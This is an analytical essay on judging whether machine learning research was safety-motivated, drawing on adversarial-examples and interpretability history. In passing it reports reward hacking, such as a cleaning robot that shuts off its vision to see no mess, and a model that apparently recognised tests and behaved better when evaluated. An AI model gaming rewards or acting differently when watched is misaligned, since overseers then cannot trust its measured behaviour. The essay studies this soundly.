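# Classifying machine learning research as safety-motivated or not

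## What counts as a safety motive, and why the label matters

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. AI safety research aims to keep these and other AI systems from doing harm. This research is hard to separate from the rest of machine learning because the same experiment may serve a researcher who worries about harm, another who is curious about neural networks, and a company that wants a better product. Classifying research as safety-motivated means judging that people did it at least partly to reduce harm from AI systems.

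That judgement matters because of a dispute over whether to choose research by its theory of impact (some writers say theory of change), an explicit account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, reviewed the theories proposed for interpretability, a popular field, and found nearly all of them weak. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to defend astronomy by its practical value. Ngo repeated the point in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team urges researchers to start focused projects from a theory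 of change. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

Applied to the history of AI safety, the argument is that funders should not require a theory of impact. Some findings that safety researchers now use came from people who were not aiming at safety. Those people could not have written a convincing theory of impact, because the use became clear only afterwards. A funder who required one would have turned them away, and safety would be worse off today. An unforeseen payoff is a use for AI safety that the researchers did not aim at.

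Most of the hard cases come from four areas. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Older work mostly showed which parts of an input most affected the output, while newer "mechanistic" work, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), aims at a fuller causal account of the computation. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build models that withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, and how to correct it if so. Privacy researchers try, among other things, to stop a model from revealing personal information from its training data.

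A list of discoveries from these areas supports the argument only if the people behind each item had no safety motive. If they did have one, the item is instead a case of someone setting out to make AI safer and succeeding, which is roughly what people who ask for theories of impact hope to find.

A motive can be hard to identify even in a familiar story. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), addressed to interpretability researchers, recounts how the Venetian Senate doubled Galileo's salary for a telescope that could pick out distant ships. The senators had a military interest in the telescope and did not intend to fund astronomy. It says Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky out of plain curiosity. A reader objected that Galileo had wrestled for years with the great questions of his time and hoped to shed light on them. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph.

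The two camps disagree mainly about how much undirected research the field should do, a narrower dispute than the titles of their essays suggest. The DeepMind team concede that undirected science may well produce the most important insights, and want some fraction of the field to pursue it. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so they recommend a check after about two weeks of exploration. Charbel-Raphaël, in a later review of the 2023 essay, admitted having been too dismissive of the value of understanding models, but still thought it too easy to claim that an agenda will help without asking how. A list of unforeseen payoffs is only weak evidence about the right proportion, because it leaves out the curiosity-driven research that never helped safety and the research that made AI more dangerous. One commenter under the DeepMind post pointed out that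 curiosity had driven much of AI's progress.

### Four senses of motive

People who argue about whether some piece of work was "motivated by safety" are often talking about different things.

The motive that authors state in their paper is the easiest to check. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) excluded papers whose stated motivation showed no clear need for safe AI. This was one of three criteria they used to cut nearly 2,800 search results to 383. Anyone can repeat such a check, but authors also choose how to frame their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that two teams could report similar experiments and only one present them as a contribution to the safety of future systems. The authors who do so, they note, will tend to be those who already think safety is about such systems.

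A private motive is a purpose that the researcher held at the time but left out of the paper. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) note that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems, and that authors are more likely to explain it by the smaller problems because they are more concrete. Researchers may also leave out a motive to avoid embarrassment. Riedel and Deibel compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), which collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They chose not to exclude papers merely for failing to mention the subject, because colleagues at some institutions would find the mention too weird. The drawback of private motives is that an outsider usually learns of them later and from the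 researcher.

Institutional motive is the employer's or funder's purpose in supporting the work, and it can differ from the researcher's own motive. For example, a foundation worried about catastrophe may fund someone who only wants to understand neural networks, or a company that wants a product may employ a researcher who is worried about catastrophe.

Then there is the counterfactual test, the question whether anyone would have done the work had nobody worried about AI safety. Riedel applied it to papers on robustness by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and judged them borderline for the database because they would probably have appeared anyway. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected that similar papers might well have come out within three years, but that this was an unreasonable standard to set, and that counterfactual impact has little to do with motivation. On the last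 point Steinhardt seems plainly right. A person can care a great deal about safety and still produce something that others would have produced for money a little later. The test earns its place for another reason: it bears directly on whether safety would have got the result without anybody aiming at it. (Riedel answered that "motivated" had never referred to an author's altruism, only to whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to safety results, which is nearer to a theory of impact than to a motive.)

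These senses also apply to different units. A stated motive applies to a paper, a private motive to a person (co-authors may have different ones), and an institution's purpose to a grant or a job. The counterfactual test makes most sense for a whole research programme, since a single paper nearly always has a close substitute and a programme may not.

Coders can make mistakes when they take a label that fits one unit, such as a laboratory, and apply it to another, such as a project. Bau divides a single laboratory's work into research on catching deception in AI, on widening human understanding, and on what it means to think, so any one label for the laboratory would be wrong for much of its output. DeepMind's interpretability team describe their overall priority as helping artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) to go well, but they leave room for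 projects in which researchers follow their curiosity and look for a useful task afterwards. The programme is safety-motivated on any reading, though whether each project is depends on how far one thinks the programme's purpose extends to its projects.

### Narrow and broad safety

Even after settling what "motive" means, a coder has to decide which harms count. In the narrow sense, safety means preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI, while in the broad sense it means preventing any serious AI harm or failure, including a biased hiring tool or a leak of medical records.

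Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a version of the broad sense. They define a project as AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this with a "Catastrophic Conception", which they find in the mission statements and introductory essays of many safety researchers. One of their reasons is that catastrophic and lesser harms raise the same technical questions. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text it learned from, and research on robustness or interpretability is mostly the same whichever of the two a person hopes to prevent. This is a good reason for the two groups of researchers to share conferences, but it is a weaker guide to motive. Two people can work on the same technical question with quite different harms in mind, and the unforeseen-payoff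 argument is about that difference.

The broad sense of safety still excludes a good deal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work on whether those who wield AI do so legitimately, and work that seeks justice for people an AI system has already harmed. They also doubt that research on algorithmic recourse, which gives people an explanation of a decision against them and perhaps a way to challenge it, always aims to reduce harm. Parts of fairness research may therefore fall outside safety even under this definition. Critch and Krueger treat fairness as an ethical problem because unfairness seldom threatens anyone's physical safety, but they allow that it could become a matter of survival once AI systems have much more influence over the world.

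Published counts use both narrow and broad definitions of safety. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies discrimination and privacy as ethics, while *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) counts any effort to reduce AI-related harm as safety. Research on adversarial examples is harder to classify because *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) ties safety to settings without an attacker, which would move much of the work on deliberate attacks into security.

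A broader definition of a safety motive leaves fewer cases for the argument about unforeseen payoffs. Some mixed cases need both the broad and the narrow definition. Suppose people develop a technique to protect privacy, and others later use it to guard against catastrophe. The original work was safety-motivated in the broad sense, but its payoff for safety in the narrow sense was unforeseen. Anyone who defines the motive broadly and the payoff narrowly, or the reverse, should say so, because mixing the definitions can produce almost any conclusion.

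### Motive without a theory, and theory without a motive

A researcher can want to make AI safer without having a clear idea of how their current work would do so. Much of Charbel-Raphaël's essay is about such researchers, who work on interpretability for the sake of safety but whose explanations of how it will help do not convince him.

Following curiosity sometimes works well. In 2025 Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a misaligned behaviour rate of 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey's team tend to pursue an odd behaviour out of curiosity until they understand it, and they find well-defined tasks useful mainly as a last check. This approach worked less well for the DeepMind team, who spent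 much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret, hoping this would make many other things easier. They now think they would have learned more, and faster, if they had tied the work to concrete tasks from the start.

Conversely, research can have a theory of impact that someone other than the researcher wrote. Critch and Krueger describe twenty-nine directions of AI research and explain how each might help humanity survive, but they remark that people will probably pursue many of them for entirely unrelated reasons.

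Requiring a theory of impact would therefore exclude different people than requiring a safety motive. This complicates the use of any list of past discoveries as evidence. If the researchers had no safety motive, they probably had no theory of impact either, so the case is evidence against both requirements. If they did have the motive but could not have supplied a theory, the case may still be evidence against requiring one. Sorting discoveries by motive is a rough substitute for the question a funder faces, and it errs in a known direction by excluding some cases that Ngo could fairly count.

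### One invented paper

Suppose two researchers at a technology company publish a method for finding where a language model stores a given fact and overwriting it. In the introduction, they write that the method could help firms delete personal information from their models. The lead researcher took up the topic out of fear that far more advanced systems might conceal what they know, but the paper doesn't mention this. The company funded the work because its product group wanted to correct outdated facts without retraining the model. A colleague who knows the field guesses that without safety concerns nobody would have found the method that year, but that someone would have found it within three years because of the product group's needs.

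| Test | Safety-motivated in the broad sense? | Safety-motivated in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | Yes, because leaks of personal data are a harm | No |
| Private motive (lead researcher) | Yes | Yes |
| Institutional motive | No | No |
| Counterfactual test | Yes if a delay of up to three years counts, otherwise no | Same answer |

The second researcher just likes working out how networks store information, so a coder who labels authors instead of papers would label one researcher as safety-motivated and the other as not.

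The theory of impact also doesn't match the motive. The lead researcher had a narrow safety motive but never worked out how overwriting facts would expose a system that conceals them. The sentence about deleting personal information gives a good theory of impact, but for a harm the lead researcher had thought little about. A funder who cared only about catastrophe would have found nothing relevant in the proposal, while one who accepted any serious harm would have approved it because of a sentence that had played no part in the decision to do the work.

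If someone uses the method ten years later to catch an advanced system concealing information, a historian who has only the paper will record this as an unforeseen payoff. If the lead researcher then says that the team had foreseen this use, and the historian believes it, the historian will remove the entry.

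## What papers say they are for: the case of adversarial examples

A historian who has only a published paper can learn its authors' purpose if they wrote it down. Machine learning researchers usually state only a technical purpose, such as making a model more accurate. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) measured how often they also connect their project to a need of society. The study covered 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, nearly all of them from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and placed the paper on a four-step scale.

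Authors mentioned no societal need in 68% of the papers. In another 17% they named a need without explaining how the work would meet it, in 11% they gave some explanation, and in 4% they argued that connection rigorously. They mentioned no possible negative effect in 98 of the 100 papers, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces.

To check consistency, pairs of coders both labelled 40% of the papers. On the question of societal need, their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to trust the overall shares, but two careful readers would still sometimes put the same paper on different steps.

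Societal needs include more than safety. The coders accepted a wish to serve more languages, for example, which has little to do with preventing harm. The share of authors who stated a safety motive, even in the broad sense, was therefore probably well below the 32% who named any societal need.

Birhane and colleagues had a good reason for choosing conference papers. Space is short, so researchers must choose what to emphasise, and they write to persuade reviewers from their own field. The papers are therefore good evidence of what researchers think their colleagues value, but poor evidence of what the researchers privately care about.

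The part of a paper that a coder reads also matters. When authors mentioned the real world, they mostly did so in the introduction and seldom returned to it, so a coder who reads only abstracts will miss many of these remarks. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) has this limitation and proposes introductions and full papers as a next step. Birhane's team also tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured easily spotted values and missed subtler ones.

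Twelve of the 100 papers, all from 2018 or 2019, appear from their titles to be about adversarial robustness. The coders found no societal need in five of them, a need without a justification in six, and a partly justified need in one. Seven of the 12 therefore included a need, compared with about a third of the whole sample. The numbers are small, but the difference isn't surprising, since the threat of an attack is an easy way to open an introduction.

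One of the five papers without a societal need is by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, on a defence called randomized smoothing. The coders tagged a sentence about that defence, evidently from this paper, as expressing the value of security. Under their scheme, then, authors can value security without naming any need of society. Someone who treats every mention of security as a safety motive would label the paper the other way. (Another of the five is by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks's robustness papers are the ones that Riedel and Steinhardt disagreed about.)

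### Why authors leave catastrophe out

Authors had particular reasons to keep quiet about the narrow kind of safety. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI, which they treat as the risk of human extinction, at any length. They suggested four reasons for this:

- Existential safety involves so many people, living and future, that it is a hard goal for any single researcher to pursue.
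- Computer scientists have had no habit of assessing, in their publications, the harm that new technologies might do.
- Most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, which make more concrete examples.
- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press coverage has put some academics off.

The difficulty of the goal would keep people from working on existential safety at all, so it explains missing research better than it explains hidden motives. But habit, the appeal of concrete examples and the fear of sounding like science fiction could lead someone who does the work for safety reasons to describe it as something else.

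A paper's failure to mention AI catastrophe may be only weak evidence that its author isn't trying to prevent one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten researchers on a topic privately hopes to prevent an AI catastrophe, that nine in ten of those leave the hope out of their papers, and that nobody else claims to have it. If a paper doesn't mention catastrophe, the probability that its author has this motive falls from 10% to about 9%. If only one in five of the worried researchers left it out, the probability would fall to about 2%. The strength of the evidence depends on how often researchers with the motive mention it, which a reader can't learn from the paper.

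Critch and Krueger did not measure any of their four reasons. The finding about harm by Birhane and colleagues supports the habit explanation, since authors who almost never mention harm are unlikely to mention extinction. Critch and Krueger also quote a 2018 proposal from a group of computing researchers, who compared their field to a medical profession that writes only about the benefits of its treatments. The group wanted peer reviewers to require a discussion of both good and bad effects. Under such a rule, more papers would discuss harm, but these statements would be less informative because some authors would write them only to satisfy the reviewers.

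A paper's omission of security is slightly better evidence of its purpose. Researchers in 2018 had no reason to be embarrassed about mentioning attackers, and many did mention them. If a paper on adversarial examples left security out, it was most likely written for some other reason.

### From spam filters to a puzzle about neural networks

Researchers have published several reasons for studying adversarial examples, and the order in which those reasons appeared matters for the argument about unforeseen payoffs. Goodfellow (2016), who had worked on the topic since its early days in deep learning, began its history in his lecture slides with a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues about fooling a spam filter, followed by a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues about evading machine learning models already in use.

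Researchers in this older tradition wanted to stop spammers and malware writers who were already trying to get past automatic filters. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) cite with approval a filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to cope with spammers who misspelled the words that filters looked for. The filter's designers had a real system to protect and had seen what the attackers were doing.

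It is less clear whether this counts as safety-motivated, because a person causes the harm and the learning system fails to prevent it. The definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend concerns harms from the development and deployment of AI, so it fits a spam filter poorly. A coder who counts any serious failure of an AI system could include malware detection but might hesitate over junk mail. A coder who follows *AI Safety vs. AI Security* and ties safety to settings without an attacker would exclude both.

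*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that made adversarial examples famous, reported two surprising findings about image-recognition networks. The first concerned interpretability. Researchers had been trying to understand networks by collecting the images that most activated a single unit, the smallest working part of a network. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units produced collections that looked just as meaningful, which cast doubt on the idea that individual units have a special role.

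The other surprise was that a small change to an image could make a network give a wrong answer. People had assumed that a network that recognises a picture would also recognise a nearly identical one. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would cause an error, and they found one for every image they tried, usually too small for a person to notice. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including some trained on different pictures, so the errors were not specific to one model.

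"Intriguing properties of neural networks" mentions no attacker or harm in its abstract or introduction. It describes "counter-intuitive properties" and "blind spots", and the intended use was better training. In a first trial on handwritten digits, mixing altered images into the training data brought a small network's error rate below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% for a network of that size trained with one standard technique and about 1.3% with another.

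Judged by its stated motive, then, this paper was not safety-motivated. Some later evidence supports that reading. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that much of the research on small changes grew out of these observations "with no security motivation attached", and Goodfellow is an author of both papers. But he is only one of the seven original authors, he was writing five years later, and the remark is about security, so it doesn't settle whether any of the seven privately worried about where AI was heading.

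A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, set out to explain why the errors happen. It argued that neural networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, so the effects of tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up. A very simple model can fail in the same way if it has enough inputs. The usual guess had been nearly the opposite, that networks are too irregular, with odd pockets where their answers go wrong.

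The explanation led to a much faster way of producing adversarial examples, which made it practical to train on them. One network's error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version reached about 0.78%. The error rate on altered images fell far more, from 89.4% to 17.9%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents the gain on ordinary images as a main result and reports it in the abstract. The worry it expresses is about whether models understand their tasks. It compares the success of current models to a Potemkin village, a convincing front that collapses when someone looks in an unusual place, and calls the discovery of the flaw an opportunity to fix it. "Not safety-motivated" seems the better label for the text, because it names no one who would suffer from the failures and a misread digit is not a serious harm. A coder could just about read the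 wish to fix the flaw as a wish to prevent failures of AI systems.

Researchers soon began to cite security as a reason for this work too. In the abstract of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Goodfellow, Alexey Kurakin and Samy Bengio warned that an attacker could use adversarial examples even without access to the model. Goodfellow kept the earlier reason as well, asking in his slides from October of that year how adversarial examples could improve machine learning "even when there is no adversary".

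### Security and safety in the same sentence

Also in 2016, researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.), which influenced how machine learning researchers talked about safety. The paper defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It listed security separately as a related topic, along with privacy and fairness, and described security as the study of what a malicious adversary can do to a system.

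Adversarial examples nonetheless appear in the main part of the agenda, under reward hacking. A designer usually trains an autonomous system by rewarding it for doing well, and the system may find a way to collect the reward without doing the job. In one of the agenda's examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut off its vision. For more abstract goals, the designer may need a neural network to judge whether the system has succeeded. If small changes to the network's input can fool it, a system trained to get high rewards may find those changes. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as one possible remedy, but added that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking.

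Here the system being trained does the searching, rather than a human attacker, because the training rewards whatever scores well. Szegedy and colleagues mentioned nothing like this when they stated their purpose, so on the published record this is a good candidate for an unforeseen benefit. Researchers who were puzzled by image classifiers found something that safety researchers later needed. At this stage, though, the benefit was a warning and a suggested remedy, and nobody had yet shown that either made a system safer.

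"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also shows how authors choose a frame. Amodei and colleagues wrote that there was no need to invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligent systems, which could lead to vague speculation, and they preferred to describe the risk through practical problems in current systems. Yet they also hoped the work would be useful against long-term risks, and they credited earlier informal writing on safety by two of the coauthors as an inspiration. Critch and Krueger cite the paper for their point about concrete examples. A coder who asks about broad safety can classify it easily. One who asks about narrow safety finds that Amodei and colleagues mention the larger danger and then deliberately steer the discussion away from it. That coder would need to know what they have said elsewhere, and one of them, Chris Olah, has said a good deal.

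In February 2017, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, a post by Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four others, combined two different kinds of argument for studying adversarial examples, one about security and one about safety. It recommended them as a topic for security research on the grounds that they pose "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers can tackle soon.

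The security argument depends on an attacker. The authors defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and their main illustration was an altered stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a different sign. The safety argument applies even if nobody would ever carry out an attack. It concerns what they saw as one of the hardest questions in the field, how to make sure that systems far more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend. They wrote that adversarial examples help with this question by showing that even simple systems already behave in ways that nobody intended.

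So the post states a narrow safety motive, or something close to one, for a topic that two of the original authors had presented a little over two years earlier as a puzzle about linearity. Goodfellow may have come to see the topic differently. The concern may also have been there all along, and OpenAI's blog may have been a better place to express it than a conference paper. Or the authors may have fitted a subject they already liked to OpenAI's mission, which they describe in the post as building safe and widely distributed AI. They close by inviting interested readers to apply for a job there. The published texts are compatible with all three explanations.

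The audience clearly had some influence on the stated purpose. Three weeks before the post appeared, Papernot (2017) described the same subject in the abstract for *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a talk at USENIX, a computing association. The abstract's list of dangers includes attackers who might control vehicles, pass off spam as legitimate or hide malware, but not superintelligent systems. This difference doesn't show that Papernot acquired a safety motive in those three weeks.

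### Whether the security reason holds up

By 2018 security had become the standard reason for research on defences. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, examined whether this reason justified the research. They reviewed the rules researchers used to test defences in well over fifty papers. In nearly all of them, the imagined attacker receives a randomly chosen input that the model would normally get right, and may change it only slightly, as measured by a fixed mathematical distance. The researchers then report how often the model still gets the answer right.

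Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack a real system under those rules. They sorted attackers by how much freedom each has. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can submit anything. Spammers can write any message that still carries the advertisement. People who stream a boxing match illegally have to keep it watchable, but their viewers will put up with cropping and other obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues could describe a plausible case for each of these kinds of attacker, but could not find a convincing case in which an attacker must make changes that nobody can detect.

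They then went through the scenarios that other researchers had offered as motivation:

| Scenario | Objection from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash | The attacker has no need to be subtle and could knock the sign over. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. |
| Getting malware past a detector | Authors of malware can rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working, so they have no reason to make only small changes. |
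| Impersonating someone at a checkpoint with face recognition | A good disguise would fool the guard as well as the camera. |
| Altering a number plate to avoid traffic fines | Hiding the plate is simpler, and a misread plate may only lead a person to check the photograph. |
| Altering a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum | A bank teller who looks at the image will notice the mismatch, so ordinary forgery may work better. |

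Many of the defences also made models slightly worse on ordinary inputs. An attacker who changes nothing, and just keeps submitting ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, would do better against the defended model than against the original. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits by altering the background of each image while leaving the digit readable, and the defended model got every image wrong. Three papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, one of them with Anish Athalye, had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

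Gilmer and colleagues wanted authors who cite security to name a system, describe a realistic attacker and explain how the defence would help. This is in effect a request for a theory of impact. Most authors whose papers they reviewed had stated a motive but could not have provided one, though earlier spam researchers could have done so easily.

The stated motive may still have been sincere. People can care about attacks and study the wrong ones, especially when a field has settled on a convenient way to measure progress. Gilmer and colleagues remark that clear, measurable rules made follow-up papers easier to write, which may explain much of the field's growth. If so, many of those papers would probably have appeared without any concern about security, and they would fail the counterfactual test while passing the test of stated motive. Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers either to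 study more realistic attackers or to give a different reason for their work, and suggested that contributing to machine learning in general would often be a better reason.

Goodfellow defended the field in the same paper, in passages that give his view separately from his co-authors'. He argued that researchers should estimate how often a system will face attack, rather than assume that attackers are never or always present, and choose the model that does best overall on both attacks and ordinary errors. He pointed to a comparison in which one defence was worth having if attackers of a certain kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. He added that attackers care not only about the number of errors but also about whether they are easy to find, can be repaired and work on many models at once.

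This reply answers the complaint about ordinary errors fairly well, but it doesn't answer the other one, because the 7.1% still refers to an attacker who makes only small changes. The comparison also comes from a paper by Harini Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. Birhane and colleagues include the paper among their 100 and note that it was retracted before publication.

The other reply is more relevant to unforeseen payoffs. In a footnote, Goodfellow called research on small changes a useful form of basic research when it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and said that it may later matter for security. This is close to Ngo's argument about science in general. It also fits Gilmer and colleagues' report that the 2014 paper used the small-change rule as an easily measured toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 that had not happened.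 The best methods trained directly on the measure and did not seem to protect against other kinds of change.

The safety argument is that a system in training may exploit a flawed judge of its own success. It is less exposed to this criticism because it doesn't depend on whether a bank robber would bother with a subtle attack. Gilmer and colleagues touch on the connection when they describe adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people or machines optimise for it. Amodei and colleagues list the same law among the causes of reward hacking. But the safety argument doesn't justify the small-change rule, since a system optimising for reward isn't limited to small changes to ordinary inputs either.

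In 2016, safety researchers mainly took from this literature the discovery of adversarial examples and the idea of adversarial training, both of which came from papers that gave no security reason for the work. The many later papers on defences had a stated purpose but, if Gilmer and colleagues are right, did little to serve it. This supports those who defend curiosity-driven research. The spam research supports the other side, because it began with a definite threat and produced something that worked against it. The least successful researchers stated a motive but gave no detailed account of how their research would serve it.

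### A security researcher describes a move to Anthropic

Carlini, who broke many of the published defences, has worked on the border between security and safety. Later, while at Google DeepMind, Carlini used a personal web page to describe the field as the intersection of machine learning and computer security, with a particular interest in developing attacks. The page gives no larger purpose for the research.

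In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained the decision to leave DeepMind after seven years and spend a year at Anthropic, an AI company that presents safety as central to its work. Carlini planned to continue the same research on adversarial machine learning, but called the work at DeepMind "security and privacy research" and the work ahead "safety and security". The rest of the essay kept using "safety" and "security" together.

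Carlini moved for mostly practical reasons. Carlini complained that DeepMind's leadership had made it harder to publish, and believed that flaws in machine learning should be public by default so that researchers can learn from one another. Working at a company that trains large models would also give Carlini a chance to influence them before release. The alternatives, founding a security nonprofit or applying for a university post, would have been harder to abandon if they went badly. After talking with people at Anthropic for more than twenty hours, Carlini was fairly confident that they had the same safety concerns.

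Carlini was also open about doubts. The essay says that full artificial general intelligence within two or three years is unlikely, but that everyone should be very uncertain about this, and that evidence to the contrary would be a reason to reconsider the whole plan. The stated worry is that advances in language models could put "everyone's safety and security at risk" unless researchers make a lot of progress soon. That is a safety motive in the broad sense. Whether it is one in the narrow sense depends on what Carlini thinks could go wrong, which the essay doesn't spell out. (The stay may have outlasted the planned year. Willison (2026), in a weblog post, mentioned a report that Carlini was due to meet US officials together with two senior Anthropic employees.)

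A coder would have trouble getting any of this from the technical papers. Carlini is an author of three of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read. They found no stated societal need in two of them, one about adversarial examples and one about learning from partly labelled data. In the third, which showed that several defences gave a false sense of security, they found a need that was stated but not justified. The 2025 essay shows that a researcher can carry on with the same experiments while describing them first as security and then as safety, though it doesn't reveal what Carlini was thinking when those papers appeared in 2018 and 2019. Anyone who dates the safety motive by the change of wording or employer would put a break in 2025, where Carlini describes the research as continuing.

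## What researchers say outside their papers: the case of interpretability

Carlini explained more about motive in one personal essay than in his technical papers. Other researchers have explained their motives in interviews, blog posts, comment threads and acknowledgements, where they have more space and different readers. These statements are often the only evidence of a private motive, but researchers usually make them years later, and often to someone who already expects a certain answer.

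Chris Olah, one of the best-known interpretability researchers, has said a lot outside his papers. He began at Google Brain, then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and had just helped start Anthropic when he gave his first long interviews in 2021. Whether early interpretability research counts as an unforeseen payoff depends partly on what he had in mind at each stage, so the date of each statement matters as much as its content.

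### Neural networks as a puzzle

Olah described how he came to interpretability in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours' podcast about the world's most pressing problems. In about 2012, Olah was designing 3D printers and free software for them, hoping that cheap printers might end scarcity. He then came across neural networks at seminars Michael Nielsen gave in Toronto. The networks let computers do things that nobody knew how to program directly. Nobody knew what was going on inside the networks, and Olah kept thinking about that question.

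Olah already knew people who cared about doing good on a large scale. One was Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, who gave so much of his stipend to the charity evaluator GiveWell that he got to know Holden Karnofsky, who worked there. The three of them had dinner. By Olah's account, he used it to pitch his 3D printers, and Karnofsky thought little of the idea. When Wiblin asked whether Karnofsky had also steered him towards machine learning, Olah said no, and that he had been excited about it separately, "for other reasons". A historian who knows that Olah and Amodei later wrote a safety agenda together could easily read a safety motive back into the dinner.

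His first widely seen work was DeepDream, a way of making pictures that show what a network responds to. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explained the method in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. To find out how a network represents a banana, they started with random noise and gradually changed it towards an image the network classed as a banana, while keeping neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs. They could also strengthen whatever one layer of the network detected in an ordinary photograph, which filled clouds with birds and strange animals.

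The practical reason they gave for this was to check whether a network had learned the right thing. When they tried it with dumbbells, the pictures had arms attached, perhaps because the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. They hoped such pictures would help people correct mistakes in training and design better networks, and wondered whether artists might use them too. They did not mention anyone who might be harmed, so by its stated motive this was not safety research.

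Olah later proposed a very similar check for safety purposes. Someone who classifies research by its possible uses could therefore date the start of his safety work to 2015, but that wouldn't explain why he developed the technique.

Six years later, Olah still did not claim a safety motive for DeepDream. He told Wiblin that Alexander Mordvintsev had found the first results, and that he had dropped his other projects after hearing a talk about them. He remembered excitement and "really intense mystery", and was a little sad that the team had not properly understood what they had found. By then he was recruiting for a company focused on safety, so it would have been convenient to claim a safety motive. That he gave a different account is fairly good evidence that curiosity drew him in.

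Olah cared about more than the puzzle. At Google Brain he tried a few times to discuss effective altruism, the movement to do the most good, and thought that "people were just confused by me". Someone who met with that reaction might well keep a wider purpose to himself. But effective altruists also work on poverty and the treatment of farm animals, both of which matter a great deal to Olah, so these conversations don't show that the purpose was AI safety.

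The first firm evidence of a safety motive is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), on which he and Amodei were equal first authors. Its five problems are avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking, supervising a system when checking its work is expensive, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. None of them is about looking inside a network. Even a suggestion about "goal transparency" concerns a system whose actions make its aims easy to infer. In 2016 he was both studying the inside of networks and worrying about accidents, but the choice of problems doesn't show that he had connected the two.

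### The connection in print

He and his co-authors had clearly connected them by March 2018. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), an article in the online journal Distill, combined several existing tools for studying a network that classifies photographs. Some showed which pixels had most affected an answer, and others showed what a single unit responded to. Together they let a user see, for example, that a unit responding to floppy ears had pushed the network towards the answer "labrador retriever".

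"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" gives three reasons in its first sentence for explaining neural networks: to build confidence about how they will behave in the real world, to detect bias, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. Someone classifying the article would find a safety motive in the broad sense, alongside scientific curiosity, which has nothing to do with safety.

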